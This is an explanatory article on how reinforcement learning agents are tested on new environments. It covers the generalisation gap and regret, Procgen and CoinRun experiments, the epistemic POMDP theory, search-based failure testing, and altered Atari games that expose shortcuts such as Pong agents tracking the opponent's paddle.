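# How reinforcement learning agents are tested on new environments and new combinations of tasks

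## Agents, environments and what counts as new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent observes an environment, acts in it and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go, chess and Atari video games and to control robots. For most of the field's history, they scored each agent in the same environment where it had trained. Tests of generalisation instead place the agent in an environment that differs from the training one and measure how much of its skill carries over. What the score means depends on how the environments differ, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to specify these differences.

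### Learning from reward

In one example task, an agent in a simulated room has to fetch a key from the floor and open a locked door. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the agent is, where the key is, and whether the agent is carrying it. The *actions* are steps in four directions, and the agent picks up the key by walking onto it. The reward is 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other moment. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the door opens or time runs out, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode. In this task the return is always 1 or 0, so the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent opens the door.

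The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Researchers often count later rewards for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that takes longer to reach the reward scores a little worse.

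The agent often observes only part of the state. In a maze, it may see only what is straight ahead, and two different corridors can look identical. A policy then does better if it uses the history of the episode as well as the latest view.

There are two broad ways to find a good policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates by whether the agent learns a model of how the environment behaves. A *model-free* agent has no such model. It tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that led to reward. Many such agents also learn to estimate the *value* of a state, which is the reward to expect from there onwards. The spot where the key lies gives no reward itself but has a high value, because the door usually opens soon after. A *model-based* agent learns a *world model*, which predicts what the environment will do after each action, and uses the predictions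 to plan a route to the key before moving. Planning is attractive because model-free methods, as Murphy notes, may need a great many interactions before they find a good policy.

A language model can learn from reward too. It writes an answer, a checking program or a second model scores the answer, and the training algorithm uses the score as a reward, making highly rewarded text more likely. The model can also act as an agent when surrounding software, called the *harness*, passes it observations and carries out the actions it writes. A whole conversation or game is then one episode.

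### Why a training score hides overfitting

If the key always lies in the same spot, an agent can earn a perfect return by learning one fixed series of steps, and its score won't distinguish it from an agent that looks for the key. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from a real benchmark, in which a search program called Brute optimised sequences of button presses without looking at the screen. In a 2015 comparison, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

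In one experiment, researchers trained agents to move through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive reward and avoiding those with negative reward. They trained the agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones. The best agents reached the maximum training return at every training set size. Their returns on the new mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes and kept the flips fixed for each maze. An object's appearance no longer predicted whether it was good or bad, so agents could do well only by memorising the mazes. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum return on their training mazes.

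Researchers had tried to guard against overfitting by adding randomness to the evaluation, for instance by starting the agent in an odd position or occasionally making the game repeat the agent's previous action. Zhang and colleagues found that these measures do not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports severe overfitting in a Zelda-like game. Agents trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on that level but often scored below a random policy on other levels.

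These agents are old and their networks were small, but a newer agent could also achieve a perfect training return without learning anything it can use in other environments. Only testing it in other environments can show whether it has learned anything usable there.

### A family of environments

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines what counts as a new environment using the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes one environment with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The contextual version describes a family of environments by adding a set C of *contexts* and a probability distribution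 over them. Each context specifies one environment in the family and stays the same throughout an episode. The reward, physics, appearance and starting positions can differ between contexts, but the available actions cannot. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

We can define the context in the key room as the colour of the key and the width of the room. "Red, 8 metres" is one context and "blue, 16 metres" is another. The key's position is not part of the context, so it can change between episodes even in the same room.

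The researcher chooses two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent may interact with C_train for a fixed number of steps, and it must maximise its average return on C_test. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the context is the number that seeds the level generator, and the standard split uses 200 seeds for training and all seeds for testing.

The *generalisation gap* compares the two sets. Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C. Then

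GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

If an agent opens the door in 95% of episodes in its training rooms and 60% of episodes in the test rooms, the gap is 0.35. When the training and test environments come from the same source, as in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the gap measures overfitting. Even then, it seldom disappears. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the limited number of training environments, because maximising average performance over them typically produces a policy that fits them too closely.

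The gap has two well-known weaknesses as a measure. First, an agent that moves at random opens the door equally rarely everywhere, so its gap is zero. Second, the gap can hide a failure to generalise if the test set is easier than the training set. Suppose an agent has partly memorised its way around large rooms and succeeds in 70% of them. It may also succeed in 70% of tiny rooms, where aimless wandering soon hits the key, so the gap is again zero.

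Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the test return first and the gap as a supplement. They keep the gap because an agent with a small one is less likely to perform worse than expected in a new setting. Someone who must deploy an agent in such a setting may prefer one with a small gap and a modest test return to one with a large gap and a higher test return. That seems right, but a method can also shrink the gap just by making the agent worse in training.

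Another measure, *regret*, accounts directly for differences in difficulty. It is the best achievable return in an environment minus the return the agent gets. Using the earlier discounted score with γ = 0.99, if the shortest route takes 20 steps in the training rooms and 100 in the test rooms, a flawless agent earns 0.82 in training and 0.37 in testing. Its generalisation gap is 0.45, but its regret is zero in both. Murphy also defines *maximum regret*, the agent's highest regret in any environment of a given class, and *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall over the whole course of learning, including early mistakes. All of these measures require knowing the best achievable return, which is easy to work out for a toy room but usually impossible for a large game.

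### Ways for a room to be new

Suppose an agent's training rooms come from a source in which red keys appear in rooms 6 to 10 metres wide and 14 to 18 metres wide, but blue keys appear only in rooms 6 to 10 metres wide. Researchers can then test the trained agent in quite different ways.

| Test room | Relation to the training rooms | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Red key, 15.3 m | A fresh draw from the same source | In distribution |
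| Red key, 12 m | Width lies between the two training ranges | Interpolation |
| Blue key, 16 m | Colour and width both familiar, never together | Unseen combination |
| Red key, 30 m | Width beyond anything in training | Extrapolation in size |
| Green key, 8 m | Colour absent from training | Extrapolation in colour |

Only the first room is in distribution in the strict sense, since the training source never produces the others. Many researchers call any test inside the training range "interpolation", whether or not they left a gap in that range, so a test they call interpolation can also be in distribution.

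The rows run roughly from easy to hard, in the order Kirk and colleagues expect. A width of 12 metres falls between widths the agent has already seen, but colours have no such order, so practice with red and blue doesn't show the agent how a green key will behave. The ranking is an expectation about typical agents. A policy that ignores colour will pass the green-key test, while one that has learned to walk towards red or blue patches will fail it.

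Unseen combinations test *compositional generalisation*, which the survey divides into five forms. In its example of an unseen combination, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses only familiar values, but the policy has never faced both changes together. Some joint variation in training would make the test easier. Similarly, training with blue keys in key rooms of several widths gives the agent at least some evidence that colour and width are unrelated.

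The survey argues that there is no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate sensibly to values entirely outside training, and that success is likely only with added prior knowledge, a suitable network design or adaptation during the test. In the earlier *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent trained on 100 mazes of at most 13 by 13 cells found more than 90% of its targets in mazes of up to 21 by 21, with roughly three times the navigable space. This result is consistent with the survey's view, because each maze came with a map and the researchers had designed the network to use it.

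Researchers can't make these distinctions when a random seed alone generates the environment. They can choose how many seeds to train on but little else, because seed 4,017 is not "between" or "beyond" any other seeds. To place a test in a particular row of the table, they need to be able to set the colour and width directly.

### Learning during the test

A test must also specify what the agent may do in the new environment. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent gets no further training there, or, in the words of *Explore-Go* (2024), no "fine-tuning or adaptation period". Kirk and colleagues score the return within a single episode and allow the policy to use whatever it picks up during that episode. For example, an agent in the 30-metre room may remember that it has already searched the left half, but it may not have ten practice runs first.

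An *adaptive* test allows practice, so it measures how quickly the agent learns in the new environment, given what it starts with. Many tests fall between this and a zero-shot test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says every protocol should state whether the agent has access to demonstrations, free exploration, memory updates or parameter changes during the test. It also counts data that the system retrieves for local adaptation as part of the test-time budget. These distinctions are harder to apply to language models, because a harness may carry notes from one attempt to the next while the network stays frozen. The second attempt is then no longer zero-shot under the single-episode definition, even though no training in the usual sense has taken place.

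The argument for the strict version is practical. Today's methods are often too slow or too unsafe to learn from scratch in the real world, so a policy has to work reasonably well when it is first deployed, even if it will go on learning. A fixed policy is also easier to verify, since every update would mean repeating the checks. Kirk and colleagues concede that the rule can often be relaxed in real deployments, for example by letting the agent practise on site.

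### One word for many problems

Given so many choices, Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation is a class of problems, and that no method should be expected to improve it across the board. Progress on one split may even reduce performance on another. For example, an agent trained to ignore colour will cope with green keys but will struggle in a building where only the red key fits the door.

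Some recent papers report results separately for each set of contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 contexts for training, 20 for evaluation inside the training range and 20 outside it, runs the agent ten times in each context and gives one average return per set. For language-model agents, "generalisation" covers an even wider range of tests. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) contrasts the most basic test, unseen tasks in a familiar environment, with its own, in which an agent trains in one environment and is tested in the others. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robotics, where new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera don't show how a robot would perform in a different kitchen. A claim that an agent generalises is incomplete without the training contexts, the test contexts and the learning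 allowed in between.

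## Tests on unseen levels of the same game

Many tests of generalisation keep a game's rules fixed and change only the level. They rely on *procedural generation*, in which a program builds each level by making random choices, such as where to put walls and how many enemies to add. A number called the seed determines all of these choices, so the same seed always produces the same level, and a different seed usually produces a quite different one. Researchers train an agent on levels from some seeds and test it on levels from seeds not used in training.

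### Memorised mazes

Zhang and colleagues used such a split in their 2018 maze experiments. Several copies of the agent played the training mazes and updated a shared network. Another copy played only the test mazes, using the latest version of the network without updating it. This let the researchers track the test score throughout training without the agent learning from the test mazes.

The maximum return in every maze was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents trained on 10 mazes reached this maximum in training but earned only −0.1 on new mazes. The return on new mazes rose to 1.2 with 100 training mazes, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000.

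Some training mazes had randomly flipped rewards, which agents could only memorise. When each object's reward had a 50% chance of being flipped, the same kind of agent still earned a return of 2.0 across 1,000 training mazes, and its return fell to 1.2 only with 10,000. A network that could memorise 1,000 mazes still generalised well from 1,000 ordinary ones, so an agent that can memorise levels does not necessarily do so when they share a rule it can learn instead.

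The network's design affected which of the two happened. These agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so what they learn about an object in one place carries over to other places. Agents without convolutional networks also earned 2.1 on 1,000 ordinary training mazes, but only 1.6 on new ones.

### Measuring the gap in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced CoinRun, a platform game meant as a reusable test of generalisation. The player starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and earns the only reward by reaching a coin at the right end. The episode ends if the player touches an obstacle or after 1,000 steps. Later researchers moved the coin to test whether agents were really pursuing it.

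The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new random level in every episode. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so agents with larger sets played each level less often. The ninth agent played about two million different levels. The researchers tested each agent over 10,000 episodes without further training, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They did this with both a basic three-layer network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

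| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 percentage points between training and test scores. With 16,000 levels, the gap is under 2 points for the basic network and almost zero for the deeper one. About a third of the narrowing for the basic network comes from a lower training score, so the gap alone overstates its improvement on unseen levels. The deeper network has no advantage with 100 levels but a large one with 500 or more.

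The number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In a second environment from the same paper, the agent must find its way through a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells while seeing only the 9 by 9 patch around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 solved 99% and 87%, and the gap between training mazes and new ones disappeared only at about 128,000. By contrast, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that about 10 seeds were enough in a simple control task where the seed changed only the starting state. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turns an old dungeon-exploration game into a test for agents, reports that the gap was narrow with at least 1,000 training seeds.

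### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games designed to cover more kinds of variation than CoinRun alone, which became the first game in the suite. In one game the player steers a starship through caves, in another it eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in a third it hops across roads and rivers. In all 16, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions. The generator controls the layout, the appearance of objects and backgrounds, and when and where enemies appear.

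The suite has two difficulty settings. At the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. For researchers with less computing power, they recommended the easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps, which took about three hours. The now standard 200-level protocol comes from this recommendation.

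Scores in different games use different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert them before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Normalised return is (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R is the agent's average return, R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is what an agent earns after training with its view of the screen blanked out. R_min can be high. In Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, it is 5 out of 10 at the easy setting. An agent that earns 6 on new mazes therefore has a normalised return of only 0.2, although someone who saw only the raw score might think it had learned to solve mazes fairly well.

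To measure the effect of training set size, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels at the hard setting. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In a few games, the gap was small only because the agent did badly on both. Larger networks did better on new levels.

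In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The earlier CoinRun paper found the same pattern in a version of the game with coins scattered across platforms. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged a return of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the averages were 10.4 and 8.9, and with about 410,000, both were 15.2. Both papers suggest that a large, varied training set acts as an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent with others.

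In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents without varying the levels. The agents played them in a fixed order, as in many commercial video games, where a player reaches level 2 only by completing level 1. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their performance collapsed when the researchers switched to random levels. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

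A suite can have many levels but only 16 games, so researchers may tune a training method to suit those games in particular. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four additional games and held them back to evaluate the entries.

Researchers still use the 200-level protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on levels 0 to 199 at the easy setting and tests them on an unlimited number of levels starting at level 200. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same training levels but draws its test levels from the entire easy set, which includes the training levels. Those 200 levels are a tiny part of the set, so including them should hardly matter.

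Some Procgen scores come from the training levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, trains agents on 100 easy and 100 hard levels and reports their final returns on those same 200 levels. This is a reasonable way to compare how well methods learn, but it does not measure generalisation.

Progress on the suite has also been uneven. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist (a maze game with coloured locks and keys) as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation. Until one result shortly before that paper, methods had done only slightly better than a random walk in these games.

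### Why the best training policy can fail

Overfitting also occurs in supervised learning, such as when a network learns to label photographs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds a problem of its own. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), they show that the policy that does best on the training levels can be a poor choice for new ones, even when both sets come from the same source.

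They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in order to feed them. The robot can either read a map at the entrance that shows where the otters live or look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better by looking through the windows, even though that strategy was always second best in training.

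The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has trained on too few maps to read every new one correctly. The location of the otters is therefore partly hidden from the robot, even though nothing is hidden in the usual sense.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this using the evidence D that the agent has collected from its training levels. Many possible environments M are consistent with D but differ in how unseen levels behave. The distribution P(M | D) gives the probability of each one given the evidence. We can imagine that each test episode starts by drawing one environment from this distribution without telling the agent which one. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it does not observe the full state. The researchers call it the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

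If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M, then the policy's expected test return is

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

This equality holds if the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are correct. The best policy for the test maximises this average. Standard training instead maximises the return on the training levels, where the agent can learn exactly what to do.

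Ghosh and colleagues tested agents on a guessing game that used pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent saw one picture and guessed its label until it was right or had made 20 guesses, losing one point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so on a new picture it was either right immediately or wrong every time. An agent that ruled out its previous wrong guesses did better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training.

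Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are three possible labels for a new picture, and the agent's evidence supports beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in them.

- If the agent always repeats its top guess, it makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.6 and 20 wrong guesses with probability 0.4. The average is 0.4 × 20 = 8.
- If it tries the labels in order of belief, it makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

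Both strategies begin with the same guess and differ only after a mistake, so they would score equally in a test that allowed only one guess. During training, the agent can learn the right label for every picture. Once fully trained, it makes no mistakes on those pictures, so learning how to recover from mistakes would not improve its training score.

Trying the labels in order requires memory, because the picture is the same at every step and an agent without memory can't know what it has already tried. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best option for such an agent is to guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. In the example, it would choose the three labels about 47%, 33% and 19% of the time and make about 1.7 wrong guesses on average, which is worse than working through the list but far better than repeating one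 answer.

A policy can be best in almost every environment and still be a bad choice. In the researchers' proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between "stay", which always earns 0, and "switch", which earns 1 in one environment and loses points in the other. Suppose the bad environment has a probability of 1% and switching there loses 199 points. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. Choosing at random loses an average of 0.5 per step, and always staying loses nothing.

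### How much the theory explains

The theory helps to explain an earlier result from CoinRun. When agents trained on 500 levels, several standard remedies for overfitting all helped, including penalties on large network weights and random changes to the images, but adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more. An agent without memory that is stuck in a new level may escape if it sometimes acts at random. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a fixed amount of randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. It should follow the route it knows in a maze like those from training, but explore more in an unfamiliar one.

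They built a training method, LEEP, around this idea. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. For every action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three policies would always go left and the fourth would always go right, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time, whereas a simple average would go left 75% of the time. The agent therefore explores more when the policies disagree.

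The researchers compared LEEP with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in four Procgen games with large gaps between training and test returns. LEEP earned higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched PPO in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Part of LEEP's gain came from using several policies, since four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP.

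Some evidence also comes from agents that imitate people. For *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, researchers collected 20 demonstrations on each of 200 Maze and Heist levels. Some demonstrators had full information about the level, while others had part of it hidden and had to explore. Agents trained on either kind of demonstration came close to the maximum score on the training levels. Agents that imitated the fully informed demonstrators overfit, and their scores on new levels fell slightly with further training, while the scores of those that imitated the "blindfolded" demonstrators rose steadily. The theory would predict this, because the blindfolded demonstrators showed the agent how to search when it does not know the way.

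None of this shows how much of the generalisation gap comes from hidden information. Some of it may come from networks that fail to recognise familiar objects in new scenes, and more training levels would help with either problem. An agent given memory may also not learn to use it well. The agents that solved 92% of 1,000 training mazes but only 68% of new ones had memory, and Cobbe and colleagues found that memory made little difference to overall performance in the standard Procgen games. LEEP uses policies without memory, so it can encourage exploration but cannot rule out options that have already failed.

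### What seeds conceal

A test on unseen seeds shows how often an agent fails but little about why. If an agent solves 80% of new CoinRun levels, the other 20% might be too long or too crowded, or might contain an arrangement of obstacles it has never encountered. Inspecting the failed levels may not settle the question, because several possible causes change together. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then uses it to decide the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles.

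Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely entirely on procedural generation, because this reliance limits how precise the research can be. They recommend combining procedural generation with factors that researchers can set themselves. In CoinRun, a researcher could then double the number of obstacles while keeping the level's length fixed, and see whether the score fell.

Seeds are still useful because they provide an almost unlimited supply of new levels, which makes it easy to check for memorisation. They also vary many things at once, including combinations that a researcher would not have thought to test. Cobbe and colleagues gave their level generators as much freedom as they could, so that an agent would have to cope with every kind of variation in the game. Choosing each factor by hand gives clearer answers, but only about the chosen factors. Combining the two methods, as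 Kirk and colleagues recommend, would keep the benefits of random levels and make failures easier to explain.

### Searching for rare failures

An average score can also hide rare failures. If an agent parks a car successfully in 98.6% of situations, fifty random tests have about an even chance of finding no failures. *Search-based testing* looks for these failures by using the results of earlier runs to choose which situations to try next.

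*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to three simulated agents. One parks a car, one keeps a human-like figure upright, and one drives along a track. A list of numbers describes each test situation. For the parking agent, it specifies the target space, the car's starting position and which other spaces are occupied. The agents failed in 1.4%, 6.6% and 12.8% of the situations that the researchers reran after training.

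Each test can take tens of seconds in the simulator, so the method first predicts which tests are worth running. It trains a world model on the log of the agent's training, and the model also learns how the agent tends to act. Given a new situation, the model generates several imagined episodes and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. A search algorithm uses these estimates to propose 50 situations, and the researchers run only those in the simulator.

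For the parking agent, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures in 50 runs, the strongest earlier type of prediction model found 11.2, and the best version of DreamTest found 14.5. This version found 21.5 for the human-like figure and 12.2 for the driving agent, while the strongest alternatives found 17.6 and 6.8. Xu and colleagues found the advantage statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the human-like figure.

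These counts are uncertain partly because the training log records failures from when the agent was still learning, some of which the agent may since have overcome. When the researchers reran the logged situations with the finished agents, the outcome changed in 2% to 10% of cases. Some of the search algorithms also start from known failures and could rediscover them. The researchers excluded exact repeats, but a known failure with a small change still counts as new. To check for near-duplicates, they grouped the failures by how the agent behaved, and DreamTest covered the most groups at almost every level of detail they tried.

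Only a random sample of tests can give the parking agent's overall failure rate. The 14.5 failures in 50 searched tests (29%) don't measure it, because the search chose tests that looked likely to fail. The search also needs numbers it can adjust gradually. Moving a car's starting position slightly often produces a similar situation, so the search can work its way towards a failure. It can't do this with level seeds, because two seeds that are close in number don't generally produce similar levels.

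## Tests on changed versions of a mastered game

A new level seed changes many features at once, so it is hard to tell which change made an agent fail. To isolate the cause, researchers can train an agent on one fixed game until it plays well, change a single element, such as the colour of a paddle, and test the agent again without further training. If its score collapses, its policy depended on that element in some way.

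Raw scores can mislead here, because the change may also make points easier or harder to get. One remedy is to subtract the score of a player that presses buttons at random:

change = [(S_new − R_new) − (S_old − R_old)] / |S_old − R_old|

S is the agent's score and R is the random player's score, in the original game (old) and the changed one (new). A result of 0 means the agent outscores the random player by as much in the changed game as in the original, and −100% means the two score the same in the changed game.

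### Harder games and easier ones

Some of the original Atari games have mode and difficulty switches that change the game's basic settings. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these switches to test DQN, an early deep learning method that plays Atari games from the screen image, on harder versions of games. The agents' skill at the standard version did not carry over to the harder ones.

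An agent's score can drop on a harder version of a game for two reasons. Suppose an agent learns Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and its score halves when the cars speed up. The agent may have learned something that works only at the old speed. But faster cars would also hit a good human player more often, so the score may have dropped only because the game is harder.

One way to rule out the second explanation is to make the game easier. If people do as well as before or better on the changed game while an agent's score drops sharply, added difficulty is an unlikely cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea in a large study of altered Atari games. The games came from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which introduced 50 variations of 16 games, some simpler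 than the originals and some harder. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games, and most of the variations were simplifications.

Because the games' source code is not public, the researchers change a game by overwriting the console's memory while the game is running. They first work out what each numbered memory cell controls. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Some values are stored in more than one cell. In Pong, for instance, the position of the opponent's paddle is in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.

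### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The agent controls the right-hand paddle. The game controls the left-hand one, moving it up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually at about the same height as the ball.

To return the ball, the agent must move its paddle level with the ball. It can get the ball's height from the ball itself or estimate it from the opponent's paddle, and both methods earn about the same reward in training. The opponent's paddle is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

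The researchers separated the two cues with a variation called "lazy enemy". At every step, their program compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is heading towards the agent, the program writes the opponent's old position back into memory, which freezes the opponent's paddle until the agent hits the ball. The ball moves as before and the opponent starts moving later, so the game should be no harder for the agent. However, the agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height as the ball approaches.

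A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. When the opponent froze, the average score fell from 18 to −15 for agents trained with PPO and from 19 to −15 for DQN agents. A random player scores −20.6 in both versions, so the PPO agents' margin over random play fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6.

This weakness had not shown up in the agents' ordinary play or in *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice of action. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be following the ball. But a map shows only that a region matters, not how the agent uses it.

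The result with the frozen paddle does not by itself prove that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. Freezing the paddle also creates scenes that never occur in training, in which the ball approaches the agent while the opponent's paddle is at a different height, and a network might respond badly to any unfamiliar scene. Earlier work by the same group, cited in the 2024 paper, gives the shortcut explanation some further support, because hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball. A more direct test would move the opponent's paddle to different heights while keeping the ball's path the same. If the agent's paddle followed the opponent's, the agent would have to be using the opponent's position.

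Not every agent that learns from pixels depends on this cue. For agents trained with IMPALA, an algorithm designed to train on many machines at once, the score fell only from 9 to 6.

### The comparison with people

In the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. Each agent had trained on the original version of one game for 200 million frames, which is over a month of continuous play at the console's usual 60 frames per second. They tested the agents on 17 games with one to four variations each, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

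To find out whether the variations were really easier, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The researchers deliberately did not recruit professional gamers, and paid a bonus for high scores.

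The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The right figure for the analysis is probably 128, because according to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems. The paper also gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, but its full list has 32.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on two. The agents' scores fell on most of the games, often to the level of a random player. IMPALA was the most robust of the six algorithms, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. The table shows average scores for eight games before and after the change.

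| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent freezes after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Drifting ice blocks line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
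| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Maze has a different layout | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People scored lower on the changed versions of two games, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. The changed version of Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player. People's scores in that game fell slightly, from 269 to 242, while the scores of all five algorithms tested on it fell to zero.

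Small details of a change can matter a lot. Turning Breakout's paddle and ball red ruined the PPO agents' play, but turning all the bricks red did not (they scored 391 before and 413 after). Moving the Space Invaders shields by three pixels, which people may not notice, reduced PPO's performance by 19% and DQN's by 91%. In Freeway, PPO agents scored only 8 in the stopped-car version that people also played, but 39 in another version with the stopped cars at the edge, so stopped cars alone didn't cause the low score. Perhaps the agents had learned to wait for cars to pass and got stuck behind parked ones, though the scores can't confirm this.

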